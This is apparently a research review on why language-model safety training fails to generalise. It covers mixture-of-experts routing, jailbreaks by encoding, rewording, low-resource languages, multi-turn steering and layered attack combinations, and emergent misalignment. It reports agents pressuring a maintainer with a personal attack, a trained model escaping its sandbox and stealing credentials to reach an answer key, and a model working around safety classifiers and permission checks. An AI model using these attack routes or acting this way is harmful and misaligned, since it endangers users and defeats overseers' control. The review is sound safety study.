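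Rarely used experts are also active much more often than rarely active features. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per token. If it used them equally, each would process 62,500 of every million tokens. An expert selected a hundredth as often would still process 625. Developers usually add a loss that encourages even use because, as *RouterInterp* (2026) notes, models otherwise tend to rely on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. But experts used evenly across all of the training text can still be used very unevenly on safety prompts.

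Reinforcement learning does little to even this out. Standard routing is deterministic, so the same text always passes through the same experts, however many responses the model samples. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves other routes unexplored. Developers also often use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. Jin and colleagues describe how small numerical differences or outdated weights can make the two programs route the same text to different experts. An expert that helped produce a harmful response may then get no gradient from it.

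### Safety depends on a few experts

*SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that were consistently among the most active on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreak versions of them. It then stopped the router from selecting those experts and measured how often the models still refused plain harmful requests.

| Model | Routed experts | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
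| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 1,440 | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 1,728 | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

A loss of about 20 points is large for so few experts, and it depended on which ones the researchers disabled. When they picked 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B by a less careful method, refusals fell by only 7 points. Still, about three quarters of the refusals remained in every model, so these experts are important but are not the only source of refusal. Disabling an expert also forces the router to use a substitute that may be a poor fit for the token, which could explain some of the loss.

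Sun, Huang and colleagues (*MESA*, ICML, 2026) found a similar concentration in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Safety prompts used a narrow set of experts and left most of the others largely inactive, while general requests used a broad range. Fewer than 7 per cent of the main safety experts were also among the main coding experts. The overlap was even smaller for jailbreaks written as coding problems, and Sun and colleagues think this is why such jailbreaks work.

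When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned different groups of experts, training the experts that safety prompts seldom use improved safety about as much as training the most used ones, and sometimes more. But it also damaged the model's general abilities, because the router had to send these experts many more tokens than before. Sun and colleagues also prove that the smallest change to the router's weights that produces a given shift towards an expert grows as $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the router gives the expert. The minimum is therefore ten times larger for an expert with a hundredth of the probability.

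Experts that the model rarely uses on *general* text were fragile in another way, since even small changes to them did a lot of damage. The theory behind this is weaker. Sun and colleagues bound the expected damage by

$$\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2\,\bar p\,\Lambda$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the expert's weights, $\bar p$ is how often the model uses the expert, and $\Lambda$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its current weights. They assume that $\Lambda$ grows faster than $1/\bar p$ as an expert becomes rarer, which makes the bound infinite for the rarest experts. If $\Lambda$ grew more slowly than that, the same formula would make rare experts the safest ones to change. The fine-tuning results are better evidence than the bound.

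### The alignment shortcut

Sun and colleagues also trained the router alone, leaving the experts unchanged. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of safe responses to a set of jailbreaks rose from 43 to 60 per cent. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rose from 75 to 84 per cent on the same set but fell from 88 to 78 per cent on another.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary safety training does something similar by accident, which they call the alignment shortcut. Suppose a jailbreak goes to experts 2 and 5 with a weight of 0.5 each, and the model refuses if their weighted refusal scores add up to more than zero. Expert 2 scores 1 and expert 5 scores −3, so the total is −1 and the model complies. Training could correct expert 5. It could also replace expert 5 with expert 7, which already scores 1, when routing this jailbreak,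 or strengthen expert 2 until it scores 5. Either alternative brings the total to 1 and satisfies the loss, but expert 5 still scores −3, so another jailbreak that reaches it may succeed.

Their alternative, RASA, is meant to correct the experts themselves. It starts with pairs of prompts that have the same harmful intent. One is a plain request that the model refuses, and the other is a jailbreak that works. Each expert $e$ in layer $l$ then gets the score

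$$\Delta_{l,e}=P(\text{active}\mid\text{jailbreak})-P(\text{active}\mid\text{refused request})$$

RASA selects the experts with the highest scores, roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the total. It freezes everything else, including the router, and trains these experts to refuse the jailbreaks. It then freezes the experts and trains the router so that, on average, jailbreaks follow the same routes as the refused requests. Liang and colleagues repeat the two steps for three rounds, selecting the experts again for each batch.

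The selected experts are those that jailbreaks activate more often than refused requests do, and they need not be rarely used. An expert active on 60 per cent of jailbreaks and 40 per cent of refused requests scores 0.2 and would probably be selected. A much rarer expert, active on 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks and 0.1 per cent of refused requests, scores 0.001 and almost certainly would not be. If a model's safety data consists mostly of plain requests with refusals, a high score suggests that the expert was active less often on that data than on the jailbreaks. But the study is only indirect evidence about rarely used experts, because Liang and colleagues did not count how often each expert was active during the models' original safety training.

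### Restoring the original routes

To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues used OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model with 64 experts in each of 16 layers. They trained one version with RASA and another by updating all the weights. They recorded which experts the original model used while reading each jailbreak, then forced the trained models to use the same experts when reading that prompt. They removed this constraint while the models wrote their responses. If training had corrected the experts, the models should have stayed safe despite the forced routing. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses.

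| Kind of jailbreak | Original model | All weights trained, new routes | All weights trained, old routes | RASA, new routes | RASA, old routes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scrambled text | 47 | 99 | 61 | 100 | 94 |
| Nested fiction | 10 | 100 | 54 | 100 | 96 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 | 100 | 96 |

With the old routes restored, the ordinarily trained model lost 38 to 46 points, while the RASA model lost only 4 to 6. The ordinarily trained model kept 44 points of its 90-point gain on nested fiction, about 40 per cent of its gain on persuasion, and about a quarter of its gain on scrambled text. So ordinary training had partly corrected the experts, but most of its effect depended on the new routes. On Mixtral-8x7B, the ordinarily trained model also lost about 40 points when the old routes were restored, and Liang and colleagues report that the shortcut appears in Qwen3-30B-A3B too.

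This is good evidence that the safety of these models depended on their routes, but weaker evidence that training had steered jailbreaks around the unsafe experts. Ordinary training reduced the use of the experts that RASA singled out by only 15 to 18 per cent, which seems too little to explain such a large loss of safety. Forcing old routes on a model also creates a mismatch, because its experts have adapted to the inputs they receive under the new routes. The mismatch is smaller for RASA, which trains the experts with the router frozen and changes the routes much less overall. Running harmless requests on the old routes would show how much of the loss comes from general disruption.

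The ordinary training was also an extreme case, because it left OLMoE with a refusal rate on harmless but sensitive prompts 50 to 88 percentage points higher than RASA did. Developers who include many harmless examples in their safety data would probably get a less extreme result, and perhaps a different balance of routing changes and corrected experts.

In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found instead that routing mostly follows the topic of a request, and that a model's safety can change while its routes barely change.

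### Did the selected experts matter?

Liang and colleagues restored the original weights of the selected experts in the RASA-trained OLMoE, and the rate of harmless responses fell from 100 to 31 per cent. Restoring an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92 per cent, but this comparison is limited because RASA had never changed most of those experts. In a better test, they copied only the retrained experts into the original model. This raised the rate from 10 to 74 per cent, so these experts can produce most of the improvement by themselves.

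When Liang and colleagues trained randomly chosen experts in the same way, the models became just as safe against the jailbreaks used in training, but refusals of harmless prompts rose by 22 to 72 points more than with RASA's selection. They take this as further evidence of the shortcut. It also fits a simpler explanation, that almost any sizeable group of experts can learn to make the model refuse more, and that choosing the right ones mainly reduces refusals of harmless prompts.

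The sets of experts that RASA selected for different kinds of jailbreak shared about half their members, far more than expected by chance. Yet OLMoE trained only on scrambled-text jailbreaks gave harmless responses to 100 per cent of those, but only 18 per cent of nested-fiction jailbreaks and 20 per cent of persuasion jailbreaks, close to the original model's 10 and 24 per cent. Many of the experts that handle fiction had therefore been trained directly to refuse, with little effect on the model's responses to fiction jailbreaks. An expert is itself a small dense network, so it can learn to refuse on some inputs and not others. A gradient that reaches an expert is enough for weak reach, but even an expert with plenty of safety training can respond unsafely to an unfamiliar input.

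Training on all three kinds together worked much better, with at least 97 per cent of responses harmless in all three models. However, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 17 to 24 per cent in OLMoE and from 5 to 24 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A rarely used expert may also have little to do with safety. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in the late layers of OLMoE mostly perform narrow operations, such as closing a bracket in a mathematical formula. If safety prompts rarely contain formulas, the bracket-closing expert gets little safety training, but this probably doesn't matter much. Researchers can find where the training signal was weak by counting how often the router selects each expert, but they need to test the model's behaviour to find out whether the weak training is dangerous.

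### What carries over to dense models

Dense models have no routes to restore and no experts to disable, so the exact zeros and the concentration figures do not apply to them. Routing may also make a model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In *SAFEx*, jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B from 94 to 45 per cent, but that of the dense Qwen3-32B only from 93 to 65 per cent. However, the two models differ in other ways, including that the dense one uses about ten times as many parameters for each token.

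Dense models have a close counterpart to this shortcut. In the study by Lee and colleagues, DPO steered GPT-2's activations around its toxic neurons. In a feed-forward layer like GPT-2's, the gradient on a neuron's value vector is proportional to the neuron's activation. A neuron that barely activates on the safety data therefore gets almost no direct training signal on that vector. This resembles the case of an unselected expert, except that the neuron's signal shrinks gradually with its activation instead of being cut off by routing.

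Researchers could adapt the restoration test to dense models by feeding the original model's early-layer activations into the later layers of the fine-tuned model. If refusals then dropped sharply, fine-tuning had probably worked mainly by changing what reaches the later layers. The mismatch problem would be worse, though, because an activation carries far more information than a list of selected experts, and replacing it would remove the effects of every change fine-tuning had made to the early layers.

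## Safe behaviour on unfamiliar wordings, languages and tasks

In 2023, Wei and colleagues introduced the idea of mismatched generalisation, which is that pretraining covers more kinds of input than safety training does. Many tests of safety on unfamiliar inputs build on this idea.

### The original tests

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests, based on examples that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to look for weaknesses in their own models. In plain English, GPT-4 answered 3 per cent of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the researchers encoded the requests in Base64 and asked for encoded replies, the rates rose to 34 per cent for GPT-4 and 38 per cent for Claude v1.3.

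The unusual input only partly explained the failures. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests but did not ask for encoded replies, GPT-4 still refused 88 per cent of them and Claude 97 per cent. So safety training had reached most encoded requests, but it failed much more often when the reply was encoded too. Wei and colleagues think that what the model has already written in its reply helps determine whether it refuses. This fits the evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply.

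A model can also be safe on an unusual input simply because it can't read the input. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3 per cent of the Base64 requests, but 91 per cent of its responses were unclear. Wei and colleagues warned that larger models would understand more kinds of input, so their safety training would need to cover more kinds too.

Resistance to one kind of attack did not protect a model from the others. Claude v1.3 refused every request framed as role-play, even a harmless control request, probably because Anthropic had trained it on such prompts. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack worked.

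Simple changes have since become less effective. Shida, Imai and Kansa, in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), put the typical success rate of encoded text at 5 to 15 per cent, though they give no source. Translation, which Wei and colleagues also listed as a possible gap, mostly fails on recently tested commercial models.

### Ordinary rewording

A reworded request is much closer to the safety data than an encoded one. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, define the distance between two prompts as

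$$d(x,x')=1-\cos\big(\mathrm{Enc}(x),\mathrm{Enc}(x')\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}$ is a separate model that turns a text into a vector. The distance is near zero for a close paraphrase. It describes the texts, however, and two prompts that are close by this measure could still produce quite different activations in the model under test.

The researchers generated up to about 1,000 natural questions related to each harmful seed question, with no instruction to get round safety training. At least one of these questions drew a harmful answer for 82 per cent of the seeds on GPT-4 and 93 per cent on GPT-3.5. With so many attempts per seed, rare failures could produce rates this high. If each of 1,000 rewordings had an independent 0.17 per cent chance of success, about 82 per cent of the seeds would have at least one success. The result shows that gaps existed close to familiar requests, but not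 that they were large. Some of the questions also included details from likely answers, so they were not pure paraphrases.

GPT-4o also showed a gap in the opposite direction. When given a harmful answer and asked to write questions that would lead to it, the model usually did so. Training it to refuse harmful questions apparently did not teach it to avoid writing them.

Klerings and colleagues' study of grammatical forms is easier to interpret because it used one rewording per form and tried each ten times. The gap between commands and the worst form was smallest for Tulu-3 70B and largest for Apertus 8B. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the gap grew with size. In Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, the gap already existed after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning then narrowed it for some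 forms and widened it for others.

To find out why models answer some harmful requests that are not phrased as commands, the researchers searched Gemma 2 2B for sparse features that affect refusal and respond to grammar. One feature in the fifth layer responded to commands. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it answered 97 of the 700 harmful requests that were not phrased as commands. Strengthening the command feature made it refuse all 97, while strengthening random features by the same amount made it refuse only 18 per cent of them on average. Strengthening similar features in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B restored refusal in 97 and 98 per cent of cases, respectively.

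The command feature contributes to refusals but does not control them on its own. Weakening it on harmful commands produced harmful answers only 8 per cent of the time, so the harmful content was usually enough to cause a refusal without it. Strengthening it made the model refuse roughly half to two thirds of the harmless look-alike requests it had previously answered. In a separate check, three larger models almost never refused ordinary commands with no hint of harm.

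These requests got harmful answers partly because they activated the command feature too weakly. That feature is common, so the result fits poorly with the idea that safety training fails on unfamiliar inputs because they activate rare features.

### Less common languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes the best-known early result, from 2023. Translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, raised one widely used model's failure rate from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent.

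Such tests of finished models can't show how much safety training changed a model's behaviour. But an earlier comparison cited in *LSR* (2026) found that RLHF reduced harmful output by about 45 per cent in high-resource languages and 20 per cent in low-resource ones. The training had some effect in low-resource languages, but less than half as much. If a model gave harmful responses half the time in both groups of languages before training, the rates afterwards would be 27.5 and 40 per cent.

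Translation alone has become a much weaker attack on commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 harmful prompts in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful responses more than 10 per cent of the time in any language (17.4 per cent in isiZulu and 13.0 per cent in Kiswahili). These models are now old, and 47 prompts are too few to measure small differences. A model with a true failure rate of 5 per cent would show no failures on 47 independent prompts about 9 per cent of the time.

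Longer conversations elicited harmful responses far more often, in English as well as in the other languages. Marx and Dunaiski used 55 conversations in which a user works towards a harmful goal over several turns. In English, between 53 and 84 per cent of them ended in harmful responses, depending on the model. The rates were similar in Afrikaans and lower in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the models also produced more irrelevant or nonsensical text. The rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu rose by about 12 percentage points when native speakers conducted the conversations without machine translation, so some of the apparent safety in these languages came from poor translation.

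*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly warns that tests based on free-form responses can mistake a failure to write grammatical text for safety. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused too many harmless prompts in low-resource scripts, while others missed unsafe responses. Agreement across languages on identical prompts was only 12.8 per cent. If this figure counts prompts with the same result in all 12 languages, it sounds worse than it is, because an independent 16 per cent chance of a different result in each language would produce it.

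### A harm signal that does not lead to refusal

Small open models still refuse harmful prompts much more often in some languages than in others. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested three such models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the models refused.

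| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

In the middle group, which includes Arabic, Korean and Hindi, the average was 78.9 per cent. The models refused only about 10 per cent of harmless prompts in low-resource languages. The test counted refusals, not harmful answers, so some prompts the models didn't refuse may have produced useless text.

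Aziz and colleagues then asked whether the models had failed to recognise the harm or had recognised it without refusing. They computed a difference-in-means direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in other languages along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time, and even the languages with the lowest rates were far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

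But the scores for harmful prompts were lower in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 2. If harmful prompts in English score about 4 and harmless ones about 0, the model refuses only the harmful ones. If the scores in another language are 1.5 and −2.5, the two kinds of prompt are just as far apart, but the model answers both.

Interventions support this explanation. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in Qwen and cut them to below 15 per cent in the other two models. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though these languages needed a larger addition. Aziz and colleagues also used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language to build a classifier that decides whether to add or remove the direction for each prompt. This widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from about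 34 to 54.5 percentage points without changing the models' weights. The models still answered some harmful prompts after the direction was added, so a low score does not explain every failure.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a gloomier conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They compared the harmful-minus-harmless difference in each language, $r_\ell$, with the English one, $r_{\text{en}}$, and calculated how much of the English signal remained:

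$$\frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}\times 100$$

In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the result was below 10 per cent for nearly every pair of model and language. The clear exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 per cent. Rewriting the prompts to fit the local culture barely changed the direction, so changing the language mattered much more than changing the wording.

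A small remaining signal can still separate harmful from harmless prompts if prompts within each group vary little along it, as with the refusal directions of pretrained models. So the two measures can disagree even when both are correct.

This doesn't explain the negative values that Oppong and colleagues found, such as −7 per cent for Amharic in Llama, which would put harmful prompts on the wrong side of harmless ones. They derived their direction from English alone and took their main results from layer 16. Aziz and colleagues used ten languages and chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusals most, which was layer 10 in Llama. The two studies also used different prompts. I find Aziz and colleagues more convincing on this point because they tested whether their direction affected refusal, while Oppong and colleagues did not measure the models' responses.

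A harmful answer to an unusual input does not show that the input produced an unusual activation. Wei and colleagues, Addepalli and colleagues, and Marx and Dunaiski measured only behaviour. Klerings and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues also measured activations, and found a usable harm signal in them in many cases where the model didn't refuse. These failures seem to come from a weak link between the signal and refusal, with safety training having made refusal depend on a familiar grammatical form or on the range of scores typical of familiar languages.

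Neither study measured how rare the activations were. An activation can have an ordinary harm score and still lie far from the safety data in other directions. To check whether it does, researchers would need the model's own safety data, which they had for the artificial models with held-out task tokens.

### Combined changes

A model that responds safely when a request is changed in one way may still give harmful answers when several changes are combined. Wei and colleagues tested their strongest attacks on another 317 harmful requests, and the best combinations drew harmful answers from GPT-4 in 93 per cent of cases and from Claude v1.3 in 89 per cent.

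Shida and colleagues found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, using 70 harmful prompts in seven categories. The success rate was 14.3 per cent for a single change of presentation and 71.4 per cent for a combination of changes in format, role and task. These figures correspond to one and five of the seven categories, so they are much less precise than they look. The researchers tested only one of the three changes alone, and one pair worked as well as all three together. Most of the extra risk could therefore have come from that pair, or from a single change that they did not test separately.

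Safety data can't include every combination of changes that might make an input unfamiliar. Ten kinds of change give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, before counting different languages or topics. A model therefore has to learn something from the individual changes that carries over to their combinations.

### From chat to agentic work

Agentic tasks differ more from typical safety data than unusual wordings do. In these tasks, a model uses tools to take a series of actions, such as editing files or running programs, and much of what it reads comes from those tools. There may be no harmful request to refuse. Anthropic (2026) describes a real incident in which a maintainer of the matplotlib software library rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into changing his mind.

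In November 2025, Anthropic reported giving chat-style safety training to a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. The training improved the model's behaviour in chat, but misaligned behaviour persisted in agentic tasks. Mismatched generalisation would predict this result if the safety training consisted mostly of conversations.

A larger experiment suggests that the boundary may not lie exactly between chat and agentic work. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments in which they knew a model could cheat (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests that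 had no clear grader, or where misbehaving could not earn a high score.

The model also gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The grader therefore seems to have mattered more than tool use. A test set with many agentic tasks could still miss the problem if none had an obvious score to win, and a chat test with a visible grader might reveal it.

This experiment is strong evidence that good behaviour in ordinary tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the reach of safety training, because the experiment's training taught the model to cheat, and the results include no comparison before and after chat-style safety training. They also don't show whether the model's activations in the graded tasks were unusual.

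### A current model in longer conversations

Recent models are much safer on direct requests, but their results still depend on the setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports tests in 16 areas of harm and seven languages. Through the API, with no system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.7 per cent of harmful single-turn requests. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds a system prompt with safety instructions, the rate was 99.5 per cent. The model refused none of the harmless requests in the first setting and 0.3 per cent in the second. Neither test included the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products.

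The drop relative to earlier Claude models in the first setting came mostly from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details to try to reduce harm. Anthropic graded these responses strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

The published rates combine all seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), so they can't show whether the model is equally safe in each. If every language had the same number of prompts, a rate of 80 per cent in one and 97.1 per cent in each of the other six would also average 94.7 per cent. None of the seven counts as low-resource in the grouping that Aziz and colleagues used.

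The differences were bigger in longer conversations. A Claude model played a user who gradually steered the conversation towards harm, and Anthropic counted a conversation as a success only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table shows the percentage of successful conversations in two areas.

| Area | Single request, no system prompt | Conversation, no system prompt | Single request, claude.ai | Conversation, claude.ai |
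|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Child safety | 99.9 | 84 | 99.98 | 100 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3 | 60 | 100 | 94 |

Some of the drop is expected because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that behaves appropriately in 95 per cent of turns would get through ten independent turns without a mistake only 60 per cent of the time. The conversations also had different grading rules, and the measured rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of 14 points. But Anthropic's reviewers also saw a real weakness in the model, which sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

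The improvement on claude.ai came without any change to the weights. With safety instructions, the model handled 94 per cent of the conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately, so it could respond well in most of them, but its training had not made this the default. Similarly, the models tested in low-resource languages had much of what they needed to refuse but often didn't use it.

In agentic tests, the same model refused malicious coding and computer tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to complete a user's task in less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored completions. At that rate, a test of 300 tasks would have at most about a 3 per cent chance of catching even one case. Anthropic replaced the model with a newer version in November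 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these figures do not describe its latest model.

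## When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change how it answers unrelated questions. The clearest cases come from harmful training data, and they are the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can affect a model's behaviour on inputs very different from its training examples.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and called for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

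A minority of the model's answers were misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original misalignment rates as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

A copy trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. For another copy, Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users wanted insecure code for a security course. The insecure code stayed nearly the same, but most of the misalignment disappeared. The model seems to have learned more from the intentions the code implied than from the code. Training on only 500 different examples had little effect.

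The security-course control did not reduce misaligned answers in a smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on each dataset, the insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time and the course version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. The first training step favoured misaligned answers slightly more with the insecure code than with the course version, but this difference never appeared in the model's behaviour.

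Some of the change may also be a loss of restraint rather than malice, as *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the replicated model said it would make kindness mandatory. GPT-4o would be unlikely to put it that way, but the answer isn't malicious.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with ordinary bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone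 who needed money quickly.

Earlier safety training gave GPT-4o little protection, since a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. It did help when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, but the safety-trained model still became misaligned in many fields.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They measured each feature's activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then added each one to the model's activations and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of the ten activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding it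 made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters, or personas, during pretraining. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that would give such advice, because this lowers the training loss. But a persona also affects how the model answers everything else.

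Suppose a model gives bad advice when the sum of two scores, one for the topic and one for the persona, is high enough. Fine-tuning on bad car advice has to raise the sum by 4 for questions about cars. If the loss is equally sensitive to both scores, gradient descent raises each by 2. The persona score also counts for questions about money or politics, so the sum rises by 2 for those too. Presenting insecure code as course material would remove much of the need to raise the persona score, since a conscientious teacher might write the same code.

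The recovery of the model trained on insecure code fits this account. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The model given health answers was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code, so the health answers had evidently corrected the broad behaviour better than the narrow habit that caused it.

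Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception, and weakened those for the model's identity as an assistant. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

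Nadaf tested whether the persona representation exists before the harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B each response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was the same both times, the differences in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker. In four unrelated fields, these differences lay in largely overlapping subspaces. Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the shared subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

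This is good causal evidence, though from only one model. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether removal blocked the spread specifically or the bad behaviour altogether. Removing it after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

A single persona score is probably too simple to describe how narrow training changes behaviour. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, which a single shift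 towards an "evil" character would not explain.

### How far the misalignment spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad, but it seems to weaken on prompts that the model represents very differently from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 real chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured the cosine distance between each prompt's activation and the average activation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned six models in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Prompts further from the training data drew less malicious responses after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness, compared with −0.07 in the models without harmful fine-tuning.

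The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the response to a single prompt. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the layer with the best result. They probably calculated the correlation from these averages, which would have removed much of the noise. If the noise is independent and each group has 20 prompts, a correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would be enough to produce −0.73 across groups. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before the fine-tuning predicted where misalignment would appear. Both results fit the overlap account of how training updates spread.

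The format of the data also matters. When Li and colleagues changed the format of several datasets but not their content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that earlier research had found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models. In Olmo 3.1 32B, however, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

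The test questions in these studies are also fairly ordinary. "Hey I feel bored" is unrelated to insecure code, but it is a normal message to send a chatbot and probably doesn't put the model in a rare internal state. Emergent misalignment is therefore strong evidence that the effects of training can spread across topics, but weaker evidence that they reach rarely activated regions.

### The Assistant Axis

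If safe behaviour depends on a model's persona, it matters how firmly training holds the model to that persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, ranging from tutor to leviathan, and collected 1,200 responses per role. To get a vector for each role, they averaged the activations from the responses in which the model had taken on that role.

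They then looked for the main directions in which these vectors differ. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. In all three models, the direction with the most variation ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The model's default character, the Assistant, was close to the professional end.

The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average role vector:

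$$v=\bar a_{\text{Assistant}}-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i$$

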